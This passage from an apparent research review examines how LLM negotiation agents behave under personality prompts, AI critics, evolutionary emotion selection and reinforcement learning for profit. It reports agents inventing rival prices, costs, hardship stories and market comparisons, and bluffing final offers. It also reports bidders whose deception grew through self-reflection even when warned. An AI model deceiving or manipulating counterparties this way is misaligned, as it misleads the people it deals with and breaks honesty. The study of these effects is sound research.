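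Words such as "uncooperative" come close to an order not to agree, so Keluskar and colleagues checked whether the disagreeable agents were simply refusing to negotiate. They recorded whether agents ever moved from their opening offers, and added a comparison in which the prompt told agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved in 90% of negotiations, almost as often as those without a personality (95%), while GPT-4o agents told never to accept moved in 63%. Disagreeable DeepSeek agents moved in 47%, compared with 88% without a personality. So at least for GPT-4o, the disagreeable agents did bargain, though they accepted an offer in only 1% of negotiations.

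The neutral prompt asks for bluntness without the hostile adjectives. GPT-4o's agreement rate fell to 16% with this prompt, compared with 1% when the adjectives were included. The milder wording still cut agreement by more than half in all three models, so a user who asks for a "direct" negotiator may lose deals even if they don't want it to be hostile.

These negotiations consisted mainly of structured actions, such as offering a price or accepting an offer, with little room for free conversation. The failures therefore probably had less to do with offended opponents than with agents that would not accept offers. Both sides also had the same personality, so the experiment does not show how a disagreeable buyer does against an ordinary seller, which someone choosing a prompt would want to know. Nor does it show whether the rare deals between disagreeable agents were good for either side,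 because it measures only whether the agents agreed.

Two other experiments did measure terms, and they suggest that agreeable negotiators get worse ones. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) had agents negotiate refunds. Highly agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of their initial demand by the last turns, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. The agreeable agents also resolved the dispute more often. In another set of buyer–seller disputes, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found that GPT-4 scored lower when it was more agreeable, both as a buyer and as a seller. Among people in the same kind of dispute, no personality trait was significantly associated with the score.

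These results fit the MIT figures better than the headline suggests. In both the refund negotiations and the tournament, the softer agents reached deals more often but conceded more. Whether a softer approach gets better results overall depends on how many deals it saves and how much the agent concedes to save them.

### Greed and sabotage in a group

With more than two parties, one aggressive negotiator can spoil a deal for everyone. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate five issues in a project such as an airport, with 720 possible packages. Each party had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. After 24 turns, the project's leader proposed a final package, which passed if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the leader and a funder with a veto. About 55 of the 720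 packages could pass.

Most agents had instructions to compromise. In some games, one or two agents had instructions to get as much as possible for themselves while still aiming for a deal. In others, a saboteur did better if the talks failed, and the prompt told it to isolate one party by pushing for packages that party would oppose. None of the prompts named a package to propose. With GPT-4 playing every role, the success rates were:

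| Instructions | Final deals that passed |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that stand to benefit from it | 65% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each setting only 20 times, so the difference between 81% and 57% could be chance. The fall to 27% with a greedy leader is too large to be chance. The leader makes the final proposal, which nobody else can correct.

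Greedy agents sometimes did better when the deal passed, because compromising agents adjusted to them and the final package could over-reward them at the others' expense. To do better on average, a greedy agent must gain enough from successful deals to make up for the lost ones. A party gets its minimum if talks fail, so its gain from a deal is the amount it receives above that minimum. If the chance of a deal falls from 81% to 57%, the greedy party's gain in successful deals must be about 42% larger for it to break even. A greedy leader's gain would have to triple.

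The saboteurs' results varied with their choice of allies. When a saboteur proposed packages that most parties disliked, the others often followed the majority instead. It did more damage when the leader and the funder shared its preferences, because together they could push through a deal against the target. The assigned target scored lower in the final deal. These 2023 results are from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could not turn the instruction to be greedy or destructive into suitable proposals.

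### One opponent or many

The earlier example of the $100 buyer and the $60 seller helps explain the difference between NegotiationArena and the MIT tournament. The buyer gains $20 from an even split, which every seller accepts, and $32 from insisting on a price of $68, if the seller agrees. Suppose compliant sellers accept $68 in 90% of cases and firm sellers accept it in 30%.

The hard-line buyer averages $28.80 against compliant sellers, well above the even split, but only $9.60 against firm ones. If it meets equal numbers of each, it averages $19.20, slightly less than a buyer who splits evenly. It does better than that buyer only if more than about 54% of sellers are compliant. Yet it would look like the stronger negotiator in a count of "wins", because it gets four times as much as the seller in every deal it closes. The sellers lose much more than the buyer does. With the even mix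 of sellers, only 60% of deals close, and expected joint surplus falls from $40 to $24.

In NegotiationArena, the insulting and begging players faced a single opponent, plain GPT-4, which tended to compromise. In the tournament, every agent faced many opponents whose designers had written their own tactics, some of them ruthless. A hard-line agent there also meets other hard-line agents, and those negotiations can fail. Keluskar and colleagues' disagreeable pairs reached almost no deals.

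Whether aggression works also depends on the opponent's alternatives. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment with people in which anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. A company might therefore find that an aggressive agent gets good prices from suppliers that depend on it but loses suppliers that have other customers. If the company tested the agent only on dependent suppliers, it would overestimate how well aggression works.

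Walking away is a weaker defence against deception, because the victim has to notice it in time. Opponents could see the hostility of "The Art of the Deal" and leave, but those that revealed their limits to "Inject+Voss" had already lost their bargaining position. Although they rated the experience poorly afterwards, every negotiation in the tournament was a one-off, so they had no chance to refuse to deal with it again.

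## What does an AI critic teach a negotiator between rounds?

In the MIT tournament, people wrote the tactics, and each agent kept the same prompt from one opponent to the next. An AI critic lets a negotiator change tactics after each game. Reinforcement learning on profit gives a model only a number, whereas a critic gives it lessons in words that anyone can read. Most of the feedback in these studies was meant to get one side a better deal, and some coached players invented facts to get it.

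### The balloon game

In May 2023, Fu and colleagues had an AI critic coach a negotiator between rounds of their balloon game. They fixed the opening offers at $20 and $10, so deals normally fell between those prices and the critic could not teach a more extreme first offer. The coached player always faced GPT-3.5-turbo, and another model read the latest messages to decide whether the two had reached a deal, failed to reach one or were still talking. The critic ran on the same model as the player it coached, such as GPT-4. It read all the player's games so far and any earlier advice before writing three suggestions.

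Fu and colleagues ran this set-up 500 times with one round of advice, and 200 times with five rounds of play. Two models were too weak to take part. Cohere's model, playing the seller, refused $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 understood the game but made the same concessions after the advice as before.

For comparison, the researchers wrote ten tips of their own and gave the seller three at random. The table shows the average price sellers got.

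| Seller | Before advice | After human tips | After the AI critic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude-instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

Buyers were harder to coach. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-instant, cut their average price by $0.50 or less. Claude 1.3 cut its price by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00.

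Fu and colleagues point out that the comparison may underrate human advice, since a person who had read the game could have tailored the tips to it. But if random tips work about as well, the critic's reading of the game may add little. The coached player had other help too. Its prompt contained the previous game, and in the published example it set itself the goal of beating the last price. The comparison includes no player with this help but without advice, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the tips.

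GPT-4 kept improving with more rounds, while Claude 1.3 levelled off after about three rounds as a buyer and Claude-instant improved for one round at most. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) reused the method as a baseline and stopped after one round because the gains tend to level off. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) argues that the base model's strategic reasoning limits what any such prompting can achieve.

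### What the critics advised

Some of the advice was ordinary bargaining, and some of it invited the player to make things up.

| Advice | Ordinary, or an invitation to a false claim? | What the player then did |
|---|---|---|
| Flinch at the other side's offer | Ordinary, though the surprise may be fake | Said it had seen a similar balloon elsewhere for $14 |
| Stay silent before answering | Ordinary | Typed the word "pause", then offered $13 |
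| Anchor on a high price, then offer slightly less | Ordinary, unless the high value is invented | Called the balloon worth $25 and asked for $20 |
| Split the difference | Ordinary | Proposed $16.75, between offers of $15 and $18 |
| Be willing to walk away | Ordinary, if the player means it | Held out for $17 |
| Stress how rare and special the balloon is | Invites a false claim | Said that expert artisans had made it by hand |
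| Mention other interested buyers | Invites a false claim | Did not use it in the published game |
| Create a sense of urgency | Invites a false claim | Ignored it (this was Jurassic-2) |

The lies do not closely match the advice. The critic that recommended flinching did not suggest a rival price, but the buyer invented one anyway. The seller that could have mentioned other buyers instead told the buyer that $15 would not cover its costs, although the game as described gave it no costs. It sold the balloon for $17, up from $16 before the advice.

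That seller had also bluffed before any coaching, when it called $18 its lowest price in its first game and then accepted $16. Fu and colleagues did not count false statements before and after the advice, so their examples show that coaching can lead to bluffs but not that it makes them more common. The critics were told to seek a more favourable price, but not to keep the player honest or limit pressure on the opponent.

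### Better prices, fewer deals

As coached sellers raised their prices over several rounds, they closed fewer deals. Fu and colleagues graph the decline but don't state the rates. A likely reason is that only the seller was learning, so it held out for more while the buyer was no more willing to pay than before. Coached buyers also risked losing deals. GPT-4 handled this risk best, and as a buyer it got lower prices than GPT-3.5-turbo and closed more deals.

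The average price in closed deals can therefore overstate what the advice achieved. Suppose a seller plays ten games and closes five at $14 and five at $18, for an average price of $16. After the advice, the seller refuses anything below $16. The five buyers who paid $14 now leave and the other five still pay $18, so the average price rises to $18 even though no buyer pays more. If the balloon is worth $10 to the seller, its average gain over all ten games falls from $6 to $4.

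The same arithmetic applies to the measured gain for Claude 1.3, whose average price as a seller rose from $15.40 to $16.98 after the advice. If its minimum was $10 and it had closed every game before the advice, a fall in its deal rate to 77% would have cancelled the gain.

### MERIT: a scoring rule in the prompt

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to reward more than a low price. Their method does not use a critic that reads finished games. The buyer's prompt contains a scoring formula, and the buyer estimates its own score as it negotiates:

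score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share is the portion of the surplus that goes to the buyer. The price reduction is the drop from the seller's asking price, divided by the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. The product match is 1 when the buyer gets the item it wanted and lower for a substitute. A failed negotiation scores zero. Since the buyer cannot see the seller's cost, the prompt instructs it to guess the lowest realistic figure.

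The formula's weights come from a survey in which crowd workers read pairs of negotiations and chose which was better for the buyer. The formula predicted their choices better than profit alone did (0.80 against 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The formula has no term for honesty or the seller's gain.

But it makes brinkmanship less attractive. In one test case, a camera costs the seller $400, the asking price is $550 and the buyer can pay $500. A deal at $450 scores 2.20. A deal at $500 leaves the buyer with no profit but still scores 1.40, mostly because the buyer got the camera. A buyer that could settle at $500 should therefore hold out for $450 only if it expects to succeed at least 64% of the time. If it cared only about profit, it would always hold out, because a deal at $500 would be worth no more than a failed negotiation.

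The results fit this incentive. The table shows three buyers negotiating with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller over single products. The "fixed schedule", a method from earlier research, raises the buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget.

| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average price, closed deals | Buyer's profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Plain prompt | 99.6% | $278.60 | $22.50 |
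| | MERIT | 99.1% | $270.10 | $30.70 |
| | Fixed schedule | 50.4% | $184.70 | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain prompt | 100% | $286.70 | $14.40 |
| | MERIT | 99.8% | $276.90 | $24.10 |
| | Fixed schedule | 12.2% | $176.30 | $6.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain prompt | 99.8% | $295.00 | $6.10 |
| | MERIT | 99.8% | $281.50 | $19.60 |
| | Fixed schedule | 67.1% | $218.00 | $40.60 |

With MERIT, all three buyers paid less and, unlike the coached sellers in the balloon game, lost almost no deals. Nearly all of the buyers' extra profit came from the sellers, since the number of deals hardly changed. In a separate test, five older, weaker buyers faced a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. Four of them closed between 63% and 87% of single-product deals with the plain prompt, and the five averaged 99% with MERIT. MERIT also increased the joint surplus in this test.

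The fixed schedule is another case where closed-deal prices are misleading. With it, DeepSeek paid $110 less on average than with the plain prompt, but earned less than half as much per attempt. About two-thirds of the apparent saving arose because the deals it closed with the schedule were mostly for cheaper products. The buyer's average budget in closed deals, calculated by adding average profit to average price, was about $228 with the schedule and $301 without it.

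Profit per attempt avoids this problem, and MERIT doesn't always score higher on it. Claude earned twice as much with the schedule as with MERIT, despite losing a third of its deals.

### Did MERIT change the tactics?

Oh and colleagues report that MERIT moved buyers away from simple tactics and towards reasoning about the seller. In ten negotiations with the plain prompt, one of the buyer's 48 private sentences concerned the seller's costs, profits or next move, compared with 21 of 82 with MERIT. Much of the benefit may come from this reasoning rather than from the formula. When the researchers simply told a GPT-4o buyer to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility, its score rose from 1.12 to 1.64, slightly above the 1.61 it got with MERIT.

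A buyer can consider the seller more closely and still apply as much pressure. A plain Gemini buyer planned to feign disinterest and hint that it might leave. A MERIT buyer estimated the seller's cost, calculated its score at $450, and then also planned to make the seller think it might walk away. The study does not count bluffs or ultimatums, so they may have become more or less frequent overall.

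The instructions also encouraged deceit by giving both sides permission to be deceptive in every market type except the simplest. Oh and colleagues write that this permission raised the average score by 0.10 and the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points, but their table does not support this. Those figures match the difference between deceptive markets with several products and deceptive markets with one. Among single-product markets, permission to deceive raised the score by 0.07 and left the deal rate almost unchanged (78.4% without it and 78.6% with it), so it helped buyers little, if at all.

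### EvoEmo: selecting emotions that pay

*EvoEmo* uses selection instead of advice to change how a buyer negotiates, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. Before each message, the buyer's prompt gives it one of seven emotional states, for example by telling it that it feels angry. A table of probabilities determines which emotion follows which. The method starts with 20 such tables and tries each in negotiations. It keeps the best, then recombines and randomly alters the others to make the next generation, and stops after five generations.

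Each table earns a reward based on the buyer's results:

reward = α × savings ÷ (1 + log(number of turns)), or zero if there is no deal

Here α is a constant, and savings are the drop from the asking price divided by the gap between that price and the seller's cost. If a buyer saves 40% of the gap, taking 12 turns instead of 6 cuts its reward by about a fifth, using natural logarithms. The reward favours low prices and quick deals, and it does not penalise false statements.

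The experiments used 20 sale and rental listings and every pairing of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings, closed nearly every deal and needed fewer turns. In a test that varied the number of generations, savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and the success rate rose from 90% to 100%.

Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often saved more than buyers without an assigned emotion, but negative emotions also caused more negotiations to fail. Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded to anger and disgust, DeepSeek conceded to sadness and fear, and Gemini barely responded to any fixed negative emotion. The researchers evolved and tested each buyer against the same seller, so the savings may be partly specific to that seller.

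### Can selection explain the manipulation?

*EvoEmo* evolved only the buyers and held the sellers fixed as a control. Yet an appendix argues that optimisation taught sellers to manipulate buyers by inventing urgency, exaggerating demand and misstating a product's condition. It attributes this to a reward for maximising the sale price, which the experiment did not include. Evolved buyers might provoke different replies from the sellers, but the sellers' prompt is a likelier source of the manipulation, because it told them to get the highest possible price and promised them a commission.

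The evolved buyers could have learned manipulation, and the published conversations contain many examples of it. One buyer with a target price of $2,700 for a used car wrote that it had only $2,000 left after medical bills, then agreed to pay $2,500. Another, with a target of $108 for a chandelier, wrote that it could afford only $60 and talked of skipping meals, then paid $100.

Even in this case, selection may not explain the buyer's hardship story. The prompt told the buyer to use "emotional tactics to influence" the seller, and a model given that instruction and a sad mood could easily invent such a story without any evolution. Selection could still have made these stories more frequent by favouring sadness against sellers that responded to it. Testing this would require comparing the number of false claims made by buyers with no assigned emotion, buyers with a fixed emotion and buyers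 with an evolved sequence of emotions, but the researchers report no such counts.

Some of the conversations also failed to simulate a realistic negotiation. One buyer wrote the seller's replies as well as its own, and one seller turned down $600 and then made a final offer of $500. These errors are another reason to treat the savings figures with caution.

### Critics as a means of restraint

None of these studies gave a haggling model a critic meant to discourage pressure or deceit. Similar feedback systems are also mostly designed to increase the player's own gain. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), a model reads up to ten past negotiations and rewrites its own instructions to earn more. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives the negotiator a list of its past prices and rewards and asks it to improve.

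The closest test of restraint comes from Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), who in *Evolving Deception* had two models compete for a client's contract. The client judged the bidders only by what they wrote, and the truth often hurt a bidder's chances. In one case the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, but one bidder needed 21 days and the other charged at least $6,500. After each contest, a bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-4o then compared its statements with its private profile.

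When the bidders reflected only on how to do better, all six models won more often and deceived more, even when their prompts had never mentioned deception. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The exact levels are doubtful, because the starting figures are inconsistent. They come from contests in which each bidder made a single statement, so the share of turns with a falsehood should equal the share of contests with one, but for GPT-5 these are 64% and 94%.

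In a smaller experiment with three models and ten jobs, Ying and colleagues warned the bidder, before it rewrote its instructions, that it should not lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. With this warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini's share after ordinary reflection was 82%, and it still won every contest when warned.

However, bidders given the warning made more false claims per contest, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 after ordinary reflection. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the bidders lied in fewer turns but told more lies overall. The test was also hard because the warning had to counter the bidders' original prompts, which allowed them to misrepresent themselves to win.

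Another approach is to correct a message before the other side reads it. Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, made one negotiator use offensive language in about 44% of a conversation's turns and had another model rewrite those messages. They ran 100 conversations on each of three topics, in Chinese, with GPT-3.5 playing both sides. For product sales, the results were:

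| Seller's language | Deal rate | Average price | Conversations in which trust improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offensive messages | 90% | $42.13 | 78% |
| Offensive messages left in | 74% | $38.14 | 66% |
| Rewritten, simple prompt | 76% | $40.66 | 72% |
| Rewritten, with selected examples | 82% | $42.20 | 78% |

The seller made fewer deals and less money when it was rude, and the pattern was the same for housing and salaries. This supports the suspicion that the insulting players in NegotiationArena won because of their low offers, not their insults. Rewriting seems to have recovered part of the loss, although the rise in the deal rate from 74% to 82% could be due to chance.

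However, the rewriting model corrected only manners, so it would not have changed a polite bluff. Hua, Qu and Haffari still chose its examples mainly for commercial value, using a score that gave price a weight of 0.7, and 0.1 each to reaching a deal, building trust and improving the relationship.

Researchers have built critics that look for dishonesty, but not ones designed for bargaining. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), a critique of an AI assistant scores high only if it identifies a concrete problem with honesty or trustworthiness, so praise and complaints about poor work cannot score high. *TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade negotiations and gives its agents feedback on whether a signed deal was carried out. That could teach an agent to distrust empty promises, though the feedback is about execution rather than lying.

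A direct test could reuse the balloon game with two critics, one that seeks a better price and one that seeks a better price without unsupported claims. Researchers would need to count every false statement, since the bidding experiment suggests that a player may put more of them into fewer messages. They would also need to include failed games in the player's average gain to measure how much honesty reduces it.

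## What tactics does training for profit produce against a fixed opponent?

Training on a profit reward produces no written advice like an AI critic's, so researchers have to use the model's later behaviour to infer what it learned. Some of its tactics may work only against the opponent used in training.

Four studies published between April and October 2026 trained negotiators for profit. In most cases, the trained model asked for more or conceded more slowly. In some cases, it also began to declare final offers, usually in polite language. None of the studies counted how often the models made threats.

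### A buyer that learns from the price

Liu and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, to buy products taken from an Amazon price history. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each of 60 training steps, the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products, or about 31,000 negotiations in all. A completed deal earned

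reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

When a mutually beneficial deal exists, the buyer's reward for making a deal is its share of the surplus. A negotiation without a deal earns 0. An offer over budget or a badly formatted message earns −1 and ends the negotiation. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal would earn a negative reward, so the buyer does best to leave.

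Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget, but its opening offers fell steeply over the first 12 steps. Between steps 12 and 20 they were so low that the seller often refused, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The reward stopped rising because the occasional very cheap deals only offset the many failures. Between steps 20 and 30 the buyer raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. From step 30 to step 60 its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

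The table shows results on 128 products the buyer had not seen in training, with four attempts at each against the same seller.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Buyer's surplus share | Average reward | Negotiations with an offer over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73% | 24% | 0.01 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92% | 84% | 0.77 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 | 0% |

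Training raised the joint surplus because more deals closed, but the seller's average gain fell from about 56% of the available surplus to 15%. These figures are the deal rate multiplied by the seller's share.

### Persuasion or well-judged offers?

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, saying the buyer learned to keep the seller talking and bring the price down over several turns. The evidence for this is indirect because they did not count arguments, bluffs or final offers. The buyer may instead have learned how low this particular seller would go and how fast to raise its offers. It had thousands of chances to learn this, and the seller's weights never changed.

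Their published example, the sale of a bottle of cologne, fits both explanations. The list price was $70, the cologne had cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had $56 to spend. The trained buyer opened at $10, saying its budget was tight. The seller bluffed that it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then bluffed that it could go no higher than $30. The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

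In its private reasoning, the buyer described $30 as a "strong pressure point". But the seller had named $30 as its minimum two turns earlier, so an honest buyer might have got the same price just by offering it. The bluff may still have helped, since the seller noted in its private reasoning before accepting that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, though it also noted that the sale would still make a reasonable profit.

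The opening line probably came from the prompt. The buyer's instructions include a sample message in which a buyer says it is tight on budget and offers $10 for an apple listed at $15. The trained buyer made the same plea and offered the same $10 for a $70 cologne. The untrained buyer had the same sample in its prompt but opened at $50. Training seems to have made the model more likely to copy the sample.

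### Against other sellers

Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it had never faced. The buyer closed 75% of deals and earned an average reward of 0.41. When GPT-5.4 played the buyer against the same seller, it closed 91.4% of deals but earned only 0.18. The trained buyer had therefore learned more than the habits of its training partner, though its reward was little more than half of what it earned against that partner.

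The table for this test gives the trained buyer a surplus share of 0.408, identical to its reward. This share is probably an average over all negotiations that leaves out the −1 penalties, because for most of the other buyers it differs from the reward by roughly the rate of offers over budget. It cannot be the share per closed deal, since a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations ended with nothing. If it is an average over all negotiations, the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus per closed deal, and GPT-5.4 took 20%. The seller's average gain was 34% of the surplus against the trained buyer and 73% against GPT-5.4. Most of the difference went to the trained buyer, but about 16% of the surplus was lost because more deals failed.

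Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer on the three difficult sellers they had created with prompts.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deal rate | GPT-5.4 buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting and threatening | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| Refuses nearly every offer | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 | 40% | 7% |

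Where the paper's main text and appendix give different rewards, the table lists the main text's figure first. The trained buyer did better on either figure. It conceded less to pleading and abuse, which benefits its user. It also closed far more deals with the stubborn seller, so training for profit did not simply make it quicker to give up on a deal.

### Hard offers

Hua and colleagues provide more evidence about wording, because they measured language as well as prices. They used their method, SocialRL, to train a much smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, in six kinds of negotiation. In the Craigslist game, a buyer has a private target price and negotiates over a listed item. The buyer's reward is the amount it saves off the listing price, divided by the gap between the listing price and the target. The reward is capped at 1, so paying less than the target does not increase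 it.

Reinforcement learning alone failed here because the untrained model hardly ever tried a low opening, so the algorithm had no successful ones to reinforce. Hua and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example negotiations before applying reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' larger model found low openings without this step, perhaps because it was more capable or because its prompt contained an example of one.

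The table converts the average offers at each stage into dollars for an item listed at $275, where the buyer's target is $209.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

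Most of the change in opening offers came from imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered them a little further and slowed the buyer's concessions, so the second offer was $28 lower than after imitation alone. In one game with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190.

Training also made the model reveal less about its budget. In the second price game, Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's first messages revealed its limit or mentioned a budget constraint. After training, the buyer almost never did this, and its average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. Some of what the model learned carried over between the two games. Training on Craigslist alone raised its Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, where 1 is the best possible price.

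Unlike these tactics, inventing market prices requires false statements. The Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices or comparable items in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after imitation. The game supplied no such information, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model fabricated some of these references. They call this learned bluffing and treat it as a limitation. The increase came from imitation, before the model was rewarded for profit. Hua and colleagues do not report whether reinforcement learning then made these claims more or less common.

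### Polite firmness

Hua and colleagues also counted polite messages and firm ones (those with commitment language). Two players divide food, water and firewood in the camping game, and books, hats and balls in Deal-or-No-Deal. In the job interview, they settle five terms of employment.

| Game | Firm: untrained | Firm: imitation | Firm: reinforcement learning | Polite: untrained | Polite: imitation | Polite: reinforcement learning |
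|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 3% | 3% | 23% | 53% | 15% | 51% |
| Job interview | 2% | 7% | 43% | 35% | 12% | 40% |
| Camping | 1% | 4% | 11% | 16% | 10% | 59% |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 2% | 23% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 36% |

The paper gives two figures for firm language on Craigslist, 23% in its table and 13.3% in its text, without explaining the difference. Both are far above the 3% before reinforcement learning.

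In three of the four games, the model trained for profit declared fixed positions much more often than the untrained model and was about as polite or more so. Hua and colleagues call this "polite commitment". The reward did not depend on courtesy, so courtesy may have helped indirectly by keeping the other side in the conversation. Hua and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the MIT tournament, where warm agents closed more deals. Politeness also makes hard bargaining more difficult to spot, because a filter for rude or hostile wording would miss a courteous message that falsely calls an offer final.

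These counts do not separate true final offers from false ones. In the camping game, for example, the trained model wrote that it required at least two food packages. The game gives players priorities but no minimums, so this requirement came from the model. The model might have rejected any offer with fewer, in which case the statement was firm but not necessarily a bluff.

Deal-or-No-Deal is the exception. Training for profit did not change the rate of firm language there. Hua and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the untrained model, and firm language appeared in 2% of messages both before and after. A separate version trained by imitation used firm language in 23% of its messages and failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.5% for the profit-trained version. This comparison shows only that the profit-trained version was less rigid than the imitation-trained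 one, not that reinforcement learning reduced firm language.

The model still became a harder bargainer in this game, learning to refuse bad offers without declaring its own offers final. Before training, it often gave in after a refusal, and it once accepted a single book that was worth nothing to it and gave up all the items it valued. After reinforcement learning, about 14% of its actions were explicit rejections, compared with at most 3% for the untrained models, and it usually explained the problem or made a counterproposal. It is unclear why this game differed. Having several goods to trade is not enough to explain it, because the job interview has five issues and produced the most firm language.

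### Does the risk of losing a deal limit aggression?

Training for profit limits aggression, because a buyer that asks for too much gets no deal and no reward. This limit probably ended the deadlock in Liu and colleagues' experiment, when the buyer raised its offers after too many refusals. But it protects only the trained side's average profit, so a buyer can still fail to reach many deals if the rest are profitable enough. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in each deal with its usual seller, so it could have reached a deal in only 48% of negotiations and still matched GPT-5.4's average reward of 0.40.

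Refusals that help the user can still reduce the number of agreements. In Hua and colleagues' calendar game, an agent arranges a meeting with someone whose preferences conflict with its user's. With training, the share of games that ended in a scheduled meeting fell from 92% to 74%, but the share in which the user got the best available time rose from 16% to 38%. The comparison is imperfect because the 92% and 16% figures come from a model that had already been trained on Marketplace.

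*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used a stronger check, testing sellers against buyers they had not faced in training. The sellers were four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, trained to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A deal scored between 0, for the seller's worst possible contract, and 1, for its best. A failed negotiation scored −0.3, so even the worst contract was better than no deal. Malformed messages and long negotiations brought small penalties. After training, each seller faced two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in 1,152 test negotiations.

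| Seller's parameters | Deal rate before | Deal rate after | Profit per deal before | Profit per deal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 93.9% | 90.9% | 0.469 | 0.496 |
| 4.5 billion | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.431 | 0.455 |
| 12 billion | 100% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.590 |
| 31 billion | 100% | 100% | 0.542 | 0.620 |

The three larger sellers made more from each deal and lost almost no deals. The smallest also made more per deal, but it failed to reach a deal more often, which cancelled the gain. The comparison between sizes is tentative, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once with these settings and the two smallest have a different internal design from the others.

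After training, the two larger sellers also named specific contract terms in their first message more often. The share of negotiations in which they did so rose from 2% to 36% for the 12-billion-parameter seller and from 26% to 75% for the 31-billion-parameter seller. In another set of runs, Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, and the figures rose to 77% and nearly 100%. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 if the buyers had accepted those openings unchanged. The final deals scored about 0.13 less, so the sellers asked for a lot and then conceded some of it. Such openings may not have caused the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved the most at the tripled rate but named terms at the start only 21% of the time.

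Much of the profit came from the buyers. At the original learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% and 93% of what the two larger sellers gained, and the total value of the deals did not change detectably. At triple that rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as these sellers gained, and the total rose. The same profit reward can produce sellers that gain mostly at the buyer's expense or sellers that also find better trades.

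The check failed for one seller, another copy of the smallest model that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at ten times the original learning rate. It closed only 88% of negotiations but made 0.582 per deal, so its average score rose from 0.42 to 0.47. It was also an extreme case of courteous rigidity. In failed negotiations, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate".

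At that profit per deal, the seller would have done worse than the untrained model only if its deal rate had fallen below 82%. If failures had counted as zero instead of −0.3, the threshold would have been 76%, so the penalty raised it only slightly. The seller improved against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers, but not detectably against Claude Sonnet 5, the other test buyer. A developer who tested the seller only on GPT models would have missed this difference.

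### When training makes a negotiator softer

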